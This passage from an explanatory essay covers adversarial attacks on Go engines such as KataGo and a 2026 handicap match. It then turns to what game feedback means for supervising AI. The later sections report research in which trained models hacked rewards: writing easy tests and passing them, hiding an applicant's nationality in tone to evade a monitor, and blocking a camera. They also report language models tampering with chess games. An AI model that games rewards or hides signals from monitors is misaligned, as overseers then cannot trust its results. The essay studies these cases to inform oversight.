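The attacker was otherwise a poor Go player and lost to amateurs. On the Elo scale, its 97 per cent score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 600 points, yet KataGo is far stronger than those amateurs. A single rating per player can't describe results in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. KataGo's rating predicted its results well against people who were trying to play good Go, but not against an opponent trained on its mistakes.

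People could learn the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's co-authors, studied the attacking program's games and then used its method without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a highly ranked, independently run KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose. Other players used the same attack to beat the engines ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

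KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals had used it heavily, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. KataGo trained by playing against itself, and because it rated these rings as safe, it seldom tried to capture them, so the mistake rarely came up in training. Human opponents had little reason to try either, because setting up the capture takes many moves that look pointless and would lose against an opponent who saw the danger.

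The weakness also limits how far players can trust an engine based on its wins, as they trusted Master after its sixty games. KataGo had a much longer record by 2022, but it contained almost no evidence of how the engine handled rings.

### Repairs and new attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started a small share of its training games (0.08 per cent at first) from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo examined only 32 continuations per move. But the attacker was winning again after it was trained further.

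In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers built a new engine around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's.

| Engine | Attack | Continuations per move | Attacker's wins |
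|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New ring attacker | 512 | 81% |
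| After nine rounds | New ring attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The percentages are comparable only where the engine searched equally hard, and some attackers had more training than others, so the rise from 47 to 65 per cent doesn't mean that KataGo got worse during 2023. The defences also gave some protection. After nine rounds, the new attacker, which used less than 5 per cent as much computation as the defender, was effective only when the defender searched little. But every defence failed against at least one newly trained attacker.

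In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. All the other successful attacks in the table used rings. Tseng and colleagues point out that the differences between the new rings and the old ones barely matter to a person, who defends against all of them in much the same way. A human beginner can learn this defence from a short explanation, but KataGo apparently learned a narrower one from thousands of examples.

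Wu had suggested that the fault lay in the type of network most Go engines use, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Such a network might learn a local way of checking whether a group is safe that doesn't work for large groups. The vision transformer tested this idea because it doesn't process the board that way. It also lost to rings, although it was strong enough to win two of three games against professionals. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training the likely remaining cause, since an engine that plays only against itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

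Morse told Lantz that the obvious attacks no longer work, because KataGo has trained on the positions it used to get wrong. That is plausible for known attacks, but each KataGo version tested up to May 2024 had also learned to beat the earlier attackers and then lost to a new one. Morse believes many other weaknesses exist. He thinks the ring became famous because it is easy to understand, and that an engine's other weaknesses needn't be so simple.

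### Fortresses in chess

Chess players have long known of fortresses, positions in which one side is well behind in material but can't lose with correct play. Suppose White has a king, a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board, and Black has only a king. If Black's king reaches the corner where the pawn would become a queen, and the bishop moves on squares of the other colour, White can't drive the king out. The game is a draw, even though White is ahead by about four pawns on the usual scale.

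An endgame database gives the exact result for this position, but not for a fortress with many pieces, such as one where locked pawns leave no way through. A person may see at once that White's extra rook can't get in. But if the engine's search stops before the fifty-move rule takes effect, White is still a rook ahead at the end of every line, so the engine shows a large advantage unless its evaluation accounts for the blockade. One sign of this error is that the score stays the same as the game continues, whereas a winning advantage usually grows.

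Current chess engines evaluate positions with neural networks that can learn common blockades, so an old engine's failure is weak evidence that a new one will fail. But a high score doesn't prove that a locked position is won. The best check is to have the engine play on and see whether it makes progress.

People also misjudge fortresses, as they did for over a century with Kling and Horwitz's defence against two bishops. A player who calls a position a fortress is claiming that no plan can break it, and experts can overlook a plan as easily as an engine can.

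### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin played three games against KataGo in Seoul to mark ten years since AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. He had two handicap stones and KataGo received only half a point of komi, which together were worth about 18.5 points to him. Shin lost the first game on 17 July, then won by 4.5 points on 19 July and by 11.5 on 21 July.

Many experts had thought that even one win would be a success for Shin, and some analysts believed he might need six stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). They had some reason for pessimism. Shin said beforehand that he had never beaten a similarly strong engine in practice, even with two stones, as IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports. Morse says that the Chinese engine FineArt wins about 90 per cent of its online games against professionals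 who get two stones. If Shin had a 10 per cent chance in each game, he would win at least two of three with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ ≈ 0.03.

So Shin was either lucky or had a better chance than those online games suggested. The conditions helped him. In the online games, players had a minute per move. In Seoul, Shin had five hours per game plus overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not think during Shin's turns, according to the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

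KataGo also played with its handicap features "tuned down a little bit", Morse told Lantz. The program normally chooses moves as if its opponent were equally strong, which is a poor approach when it starts 18.5 points behind a weaker player. In handicap mode, it uses what it learned from games between a copy that searched a lot and one that searched less to play more aggressive moves that a weaker opponent is likely to answer wrongly. Shin noticed that KataGo didn't take desperate risks when it was behind and called this a weakness, but the settings may have been as responsible as the engine.

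The broadcast's engine estimate gave Shin a 99 per cent chance of winning before he had made a move. Such an estimate can be accurate for a game between two players of the engine's strength but far too high for a human. If Morse is right, professionals who start with much the same advantage against FineArt win only about one game in ten.

In the first game, Shin's estimated chance of winning again passed 99 per cent before a mistake in the lower right corner lost him the lead. He resigned after 245 moves, according to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. His trouble had started much earlier, with KataGo's strange approach to a corner at move 3. Morse remembers Shin saying in the interview afterwards that he took the move as a sign that KataGo would play to exploit him rather than look for the best moves. Shin became too defensive, then overcorrected by being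 too aggressive. Morse had also thought that handicap mode must be on, because KataGo would otherwise almost never play that move.

Shin's case resembles the story that Deep Blue's stray rook move misled Kasparov, but the evidence is better because Shin apparently described the effect himself. He had studied KataGo for years, yet one unexpected move changed his idea of what kind of opponent he was facing.

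In the second game, also with two stones, KataGo invaded a corner at the 3-3 point, and Shin chose a very long, memorised joseki that players had learned from engines. It lasted 53 moves, took about five minutes and settled a quarter of the board, which left KataGo much less room to catch up. Morse thinks KataGo played as if the sequence would be hard for its opponent, since it couldn't take into account that Shin had learned the answers from KataGo. Memorised moves can therefore help a player a lot, even one who can't explain them all.

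But Shin didn't win by memory alone. Although he had said he would avoid fighting, at move 102 he cut a large white group in two instead of connecting his own stones and waiting. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that KataGo calculated a lower win probability for fighting, and that Shin would not have made the cut if he had been short of time. His estimated win probability fell to 89 per cent at one point in the fight, but he kept the lead. The win shows that Shin could survive a complicated fight with KataGo from a large lead, but not that the cut was the best move.

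Shin played more quietly in the third game and kept his estimated chance of winning above 95 per cent throughout. He started with an advantage worth 18.5 points and won by 11.5, so he lost only about 7 points to KataGo, compared with 14 in the second game. Morse says he wouldn't call any of Shin's moves a mistake. Shin deliberately gave up small numbers of points to keep the position simple.

Morse doesn't believe Shin could have kept an even game close, even though a 7-point loss is about the size of normal komi. A player can afford to give up points to avoid complications only with a big lead. Shin said before the match that beating the engine in an even game is currently impossible.

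### Judgement and calculation

Morse thinks Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games and that the engine's advantage lay in judging positions, although most people assume engines beat humans by calculating more. Morse says Shin can read out two long lines and find that one leaves him ahead by nine points and the other by eight. Shin then has to decide which estimate to trust, which Morse says KataGo does much better.

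The search figures partly support this. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman with 64 simulated continuations per move, very few for a computer, so most of its strength must come from its network's evaluation of each position. In the match, though, it could reportedly consider about 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds.

It is harder to accept that Shin was the better calculator. IBTimes Australia attributes his loss in the first game partly to a miscalculated move. It is also hard to separate calculation from judgement in a game record, because a player who rejects a good line may have misread it or misjudged where it led. Morse's view is one strong commentator's untested impression.

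Shin won twice with two stones. Park Jung-sang, a 9-dan professional who commentated on the match, thinks even three stones would have been difficult if professionals had not spent ten years learning from AI. He may be right, since the studies of move quality support his view, but there is no earlier result to compare the match with. The sponsors reportedly want a match every year but plan to make KataGo stronger if Shin keeps winning, so later matches won't provide a fixed opponent for measuring improvement.

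Three games are also too few to estimate the chance of winning precisely. Two wins out of three give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 9 to 99 per cent per game. Shin told The Korea Times that he still couldn't say with confidence that he would beat KataGo consistently with two stones.

Morse also thinks KataGo is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play, because the best engines can barely beat one another. But close games show only that the engines are about equally good in the positions they reach. Engines that share a blind spot won't exploit it in each other, and in 2022 several of the best engines had the same one. They could all have been far from perfect without their games showing it.

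Shin's wins with two stones don't fill that gap either. Morse says the ring attack played no part in them, and that using it would have been "lame" because anyone could do it. KataGo's evaluations are estimates, and games test them only in positions that someone actually plays. Before 2022 almost nobody had tried to capture a ring of KataGo's stones, so its years of wins gave players no reason to doubt how it evaluated one.

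## Why feedback worked in board games, and what this means for supervising AI

Wang and colleagues could show that KataGo misjudged rings of stones because their attacking program captured the rings and won. By then, Go engines had learned from game results to play better than people, and the results had also helped correct human players' judgment. Anyone who supervises an AI system outside games would like results to improve both the system and the supervisors' judgment, but a system can learn from results without its supervisors learning anything.

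### Training a program and correcting its critics

After learning from human games, AlphaGo improved by playing against itself and learning from its wins and losses. No professional approved or rejected its moves. Developers have often trained language models differently, by having an expert review what the system did, or compare several of its answers, and reward whatever seems best before anyone has seen the consequences. Silver and Sutton (2025) call this "human prejudgement" in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*.

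Correcting the experts took longer, because a loss doesn't show which move caused it. Korean professionals' moves barely improved until they had engine analysis, and even this analysis only helps players who can use it. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that engine evaluations often have little practical value for people, because exploiting the advantage takes a precise sequence of moves that is beyond most players.

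Experts can also learn from a computer that hasn't learned from results. Thompson's databases, which covered every position, showed that experts had misjudged the endgame of two bishops against a knight. So even when a developer says that a system has learned from outcomes, its supervisors still need a way to check whether a particular piece of its advice is right.

### What made correction possible

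Suppose an AI system advises a government to raise the state pension age from 67 to 70 over the next twenty years, and most pension experts think this is a mistake. Several things would help settle such a disagreement in Go or chess, but each is at least partly missing in the pension case.

The rules of Go decide who won, so nobody disputes the result, but no rule decides whether a pension reform succeeded. In 2050 its supporters could point to lower spending and its opponents to worse health among manual workers, and neither side would have to change its mind about the advice. For a result to be reliable, the player must also be unable to alter the game. *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025) describes trials from early 2025 in which language models told to beat a chess engine sometimes tampered with the game instead.

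A Go game produces a result within hours, while the players still remember why they chose their moves. If a government reformed pensions on an AI's advice, the results would take decades to appear. By then, many of the experts who judged the advice would have retired, the government would have replaced the AI, and recessions and medical advances would have affected the figures at least as much as the reform had.

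Losing at Go also does no harm, so AlphaGo Zero could lose millions of training games to itself as it learned. A government that tested pension policies by similar trial and error would ruin people's retirements. When failures do harm, a system has to learn mostly from cautious choices, and it gets little information about the options people consider too risky to try.

Players can return to the same position as often as they like, and a computer can simulate Go exactly, since the game is nothing more than its rules. Suppose that the recommended kind of reform succeeded 70 per cent of the time, and that people already knew the alternative succeeded 50 per cent of the time. Under the test that required about 1,600 games for a typical mistake in Go, detecting even this large difference would take

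[1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)]² / 0.2² ≈ 47 reforms,

all in comparable countries. Economists can simulate a reform instead, but their models contain assumptions about how people respond to it, and those assumptions may be exactly what the experts and the system disagree about. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier game-playing systems never made the jump from simulations with precisely defined rewards to open-ended problems.

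A Go engine also has a single goal, which is to win. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that even in the video game StarCraft, people may have unstated expectations, such as a limit on how many actions a player takes per minute. A pension system has many purposes. If developers rewarded the adviser only for reducing spending, it would score well for recommending a policy that caused more people to die before they could claim. Fast, undisputed feedback would then make the advice worse, because the adviser would get better at the wrong task.

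Finally, chess and Go players can check one engine with another, as they did when they used KataGo to analyse AlphaGo's move 37. Engines now also help to grade language models. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), the judge of a model's chess explanation gets an automatic check of the main line for blunders and Stockfish's evaluation of the first move. It then scores the explanation from 1 to 5 for invented facts about the position, for invented chess ideas and for fluency. There is no equivalent of Stockfish for pensions. A government could ask a second language model, but if both models learned from the same economics papers, their agreement would add little.

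A partial substitute is to look for contradictions. A chess position and its mirror image with the colours swapped must have the same value, so an engine that scores them differently has made a mistake, even if nobody knows the right score. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applied such tests to a chess engine's evaluations and to language models' forecasts and legal predictions, and found inconsistencies in all of them. The failures were rare on ordinary chess positions, but a deliberate search turned up many more. The method would work on the pension adviser if, for instance, it gave incompatible forecasts of employment in two answers, but it would miss answers that were consistent and wrong.

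Experts can correct one another without some of these advantages. Doctors do so with randomised trials, although the results may take years and a failed treatment can hurt patients. But a trial needs enough comparable cases and a measure of success that both sides accept in advance, and the pension dispute lacks both.

### A panel with a veto

When results can't show who is right, the obvious safeguard is to let experts block advice that looks wrong. Suppose a panel of professional Go players could have vetoed AlphaGo's moves in 2016. After a veto, AlphaGo would have played its highest-ranked move that the panel accepted.

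The panel would probably have blocked move 37, though this might not have hurt AlphaGo much, since the move doesn't seem to have decided the game. Three days later, the same panel might have saved the fourth game for AlphaGo by vetoing its mistake at move 79. Even a panel of amateurs would have been enough to protect KataGo from the ring attack. If a bug produced a random move early in a game, the move would probably look as wrong to professionals as move 37 did, and they would be right to veto it.

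Whether the veto pays overall depends on five quantities. Let *p* be the share of the program's moves that are serious mistakes, *t* the chance that the panel vetoes a mistake, and *f* the chance that it vetoes a good move. Let *G* be the average gain in win probability when the program replaces a mistake, and *L* the average loss when it replaces a good move. The veto helps if

*p* × *t* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L*.

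As an invented example, say that one move in 500 is a serious mistake, the panel catches half of them, and each catch gains 30 points of win probability. Say also that replacing a good move loses 2 points. The panel then breaks even at

*f* = (0.002 × 0.5 × 30) / (0.998 × 2) ≈ 0.015.

A supervisor with a veto over AlphaGo's moves can reject about 1.5 per cent of the good ones, or one or two per game, before the veto does more harm than good. Professionals in 2016 would have found it hard to stay within that limit, since even after years of study with engines, professionals' moves matched the engine's first choice less than a third of the time. They wouldn't have vetoed every move they wouldn't have played, but misjudging a couple per game would have been enough to exceed the limit.

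In Go, nobody would have to guess these numbers. DeepMind could have played a few hundred games with the panel and a few hundred without it, and counted the wins. People deciding whether to give experts a veto over pension advice have no such count. To estimate how often the adviser is wrong, they would have to ask the same experts whose judgement is in doubt.

The answer can depend on the stakes. If a mistake did a hundred times as much harm and an unnecessary veto did no more than before, the inequality would hold even if the panel rejected every good move. This is a strong argument for a veto wherever doing nothing is safe, but a weaker one for pensions, because keeping the pension age at 67 is also a policy, with its own harms.

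A panel also takes up experts' time. *The Oversight Game* (2025) starts from the point that when oversight takes resources, people have to decide when to use it and how much. AlphaGo's developers could have called the panel only for moves that its policy network rated as very unlikely for a human. That rule would have flagged move 37 at once, but it might have missed the ring mistake, because KataGo loses a ring by failing to defend it, and the moves it plays elsewhere may look normal. Calling the panel when the engine's confidence was low would have worked no better, because KataGo's confidence stayed high until it was too late. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, makes the general point that a strong adviser unable to tell when its analysis is unreliable may be less useful than one with well-calibrated confidence.

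A veto also prevents experts from seeing how the moves they reject turn out, a drawback that the inequality leaves out. A panel in late 2016 would have vetoed Master's early invasions at the 3-3 point. Master would probably still have won its games, and professionals would have kept believing that the invasion was bad.

### Rewards from results or from approval

Developers face the same choice when they train a system. They can reward it for what its actions achieve or for how good those actions look to an overseer in advance. An overseer's mistakes have a wider effect in training than in a single veto, because the system learns not to propose the kinds of moves the overseer wrongly rejects.

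Silver, the AlphaGo paper's lead author, and Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), want systems to learn mainly from results. They argue that when people judge actions before seeing the results, they usually put an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because a system can't discover a strategy that its rater doesn't appreciate. They would replace the rater's opinion with "grounded rewards", which come from the system's environment. A fitness assistant could learn from the user's heart rate and sleep, and a system that designs materials could learn from measurements of their strength. People can still supply the reward, as long as they report a consequence. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

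They argue that, historically, people overturned earlier ways of thinking about physics by making predictions and running experiments. A system that learned only to match the experts of a past century would have inherited their errors. The Go professionals' taboo on the early 3-3 invasion is a small example of such an error. If professionals had scored every move in training, AlphaGo would have learned the taboo too.

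Stuhlmüller and Byun had earlier argued for the other side in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, published in April 2022 for the research organisation Ought. They wanted developers to divide a long task into steps that people understand and to judge each step on its merits. People already trust some results because they understand the process behind them. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

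Stuhlmüller and Byun gave two reasons against relying on outcome data to train AI systems. First, for long-range forecasts and policy, these data are expensive or impossible to collect, so a method that needs them will improve short-term persuasion much faster than long-term planning. Second, a capable system that learns from an outcome measure will eventually find ways to game it. But they admitted that training a whole system on results almost always does better by any single measure, and that systems trained this way had replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language.

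Some evidence suggests that judging the steps can also improve performance. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a reward model trained on individual steps was much more reliable than one trained on final answers. OpenAI added that nobody knew how far this would extend beyond mathematics. People can check each step of a mathematical solution more easily than each step of a forecast about pensions.

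Farquhar and colleagues turned the idea into a training method, and a later note in *Thoughts on process-based supervision* treats MONA as another name for it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose the action *a* in situation *s* that maximises

*r*(*s*, *a*) + expected rewards from all later steps.

MONA removes the later rewards and puts an overseer's forecast in their place:

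*rᴵ*(*s*, *a*) + *rᴬ*(*s*, *a*).

Here *rᴵ* is the immediate reward, and *rᴬ* is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's results. The system can still follow long plans, but only if their steps look useful to the overseer. It gains nothing from an early step that secretly prepares a trick for later.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned rewards for writing correct tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. MONA used the same rewards but didn't let later rewards influence earlier steps. The resulting model earned less reward but did better on tests it hadn't written.

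The second experiment used loan applications in which the researchers made the applicant's nationality always predict the rewarded answer, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. The model had to rewrite each application without the nationality and then decide from the rewritten text, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model hid the nationality in its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical ones. The MONA model didn't do this, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality. In a simpler grid world, an ordinarily trained agent learned to block a camera to collect a reward twice, and MONA prevented that too.

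These experiments show that such tricks can emerge from ordinary training, but not how often they would in practice. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and in the programming task the researchers told the model to write incorrect solutions at first, to leave room for improvement. Farquhar and colleagues' method also protects against such tricks only while approval stays independent of the outcome. When they had a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and used the result as the approval score, the hidden signals came back.

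Farquhar and colleagues accept much of the argument about the ceiling. They write that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because its foresight surprised people. They explain that the move was very good because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. When a reward might be wrong, a strange strategy could be a discovery or an exploit, and an overseer may not be able to tell which. They wanted MONA ready for much stronger systems but did not recommend it for those of early 2025, whose tricks they thought developers could probably still detect and correct.

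They reply to Silver and Sutton that the ceiling can be higher than the overseer's own ability. Judging a plan is easier than inventing it, so approval can reward a move that no overseer would have proposed, such as AlphaGo's move 40 in the fifth game against Lee. An overseer could also delegate the forecast to a research team or a prediction market, in which people bet on the result. But that brings back part of the original problem. In the loan experiment, traders might have noticed the hidden signal, predicted a high reward and raised the price without telling the overseer that the model was cheating.

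Silver and Sutton thank MONA's senior author, Rohin Shah, for comments, but they don't respond to MONA by name. They acknowledge that systems that act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene and may be harder to interpret. They propose letting the reward change. Users would report whether they were satisfied, and developers would use these reports to adjust which measurements count. A badly chosen reward could then often be corrected by trial and error before it did serious damage, though they say there is no guarantee of perfect alignment. They also expect the slowness of real-world experiments, such as drug trials, to act as a brake.

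Correcting a reward by trial and error depends on someone noticing the problem. The measured reward of the model that wrote easy tests kept rising, and a user who saw only that reward would have reported being satisfied. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, because the behaviour that the monitor misses survives. Trial and error also requires early failures to be visible and survivable, as they are in Go.

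Silver and Sutton are clearly right about Go, since training AlphaGo on expert approval would have kept it closer to what professionals already believed and would have prevented no harm. The pension adviser is a much harder case for both grounded rewards and expert approval. The real result comes too late to train on, so grounded rewards would have to be yearly figures such as spending and employment, which a policy can improve at the expense of later years. Experts can give approval at once, but training on it would teach the AI any error they share. Experts who never see a result would have no more chance of finding that error than Go players had before 2016.

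### Chess experiments on supervision

The dispute depends partly on how well people can judge advice from someone stronger than they are. Chess is convenient for testing this because the experimenter can look up the engine's evaluation and hide it from the judge.

The most direct attempt used people in place of AI systems. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes a game in which a weaker player received advice from three stronger ones, one of whom was honest while the other two secretly tried to make the player lose. The player was rated roughly 800 to 900 and the advisers 1500 to 1600. The player's opponent was a version of the engine Komodo that Zane estimated at about 1200 to 1300. On the Elo scale, a player 400 points weaker than an opponent should score about 9 per cent of the available points, so the player would probably have lost without help.

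The advised player won, but thought there was a 70 per cent chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had mostly given good advice to build trust, and the engine's position collapsed before he could exploit that trust. At move 21 he warned that moving the queen to d5 might get it trapped. He thought he had made up the danger, but engine analysis later showed that it was real, so his warning saved the player from a serious mistake. At move 30 the honest adviser recommended a pawn advance that would have simplified to a winning endgame, but the player rejected it because it looked like a trick.

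The player said afterwards that judging the advisers' moves had been much easier than finding good moves alone. This supports Farquhar and colleagues on the value of evaluation, at least for a player who could follow most of the discussion. In the second game, a beginner took advice from three players rated about 1900, two of whom were again lying, and lost. The beginner was short of time and sometimes confused by chess notation, and the honest adviser had trouble justifying moves to someone who couldn't follow more than a move or two of analysis. The loss may have been due to the gap in skill between the beginner and the advisers, or to the lack of time. Zane later wrote that he had organised only these two games, which is far too few to measure anything.

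*Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) had more participants, but it examined how people share control. It paired 21 chess club players, rated from 400 to 2200, with an AI teammate in hand-and-brain chess, in which one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses its move. The teammate played at a strength of 1500, below that of the best participants, and it wasn't trying to mislead anyone. The study therefore provides little evidence about supervising a stronger system.

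Other researchers have replaced the human judge with a weak AI model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out their measure of success, the share of the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (ceiling − weak teacher's score).

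The ceiling is the score of the same large model when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 30, the ceiling is 50 and the student reaches 40, the student has recovered half of the gap. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues found decent results when teacher and student were close in size, but larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap. This was less encouraging than the results on standard language tasks, where larger students recovered more.

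*Trust Functions* (2026) reports much better results on Lichess puzzles. It trains a separate function to predict which of the weak teacher's answers to trust, then trains the student only on the puzzles that function rates highest. One teacher scored 6.9, while its largest student scored 39.9 when trained on correct answers. In four of eight combinations of teacher and student, the filtered students did significantly better than students trained on correct answers, and in one they did almost equally well. With the other family of models, the filter narrowed the gap but didn't reliably close it.

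But the trust function itself learned from puzzles with known solutions. The method is therefore useful where someone can check a sample of answers, as in chess, and much less useful for pension advice, which is harder to check. The students were also language models learning to solve puzzles, and they were much weaker than a chess engine, so the experiment doesn't test supervision of a superhuman player.

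Work outside chess gives a better idea of how the number of advisers and the size of the gap matter. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which a judge heard either one adviser or two who argued for opposite answers. Judges were less accurate with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time than with two opposing advisers. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the adviser hid the relevant evidence. In *Deception Chess*, the honest adviser could contradict the liars, but a person who asks one AI system for advice has no other adviser to contradict it.

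Supervising a much stronger system remains difficult even when an opponent argues against it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study of four games in which an overseer with a lower Elo rating tried to supervise a stronger system. Debate worked best of the methods tested at a given rating gap, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system got stronger.

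A larger version of *Deception Chess* could measure the same decline with human judges. It would need many more players, several sizes of rating gap, and comparison games in which all the advisers were honest. The experimenters could then use Stockfish to evaluate every suggestion the judge accepted or refused, which would give them more data than one result per game.
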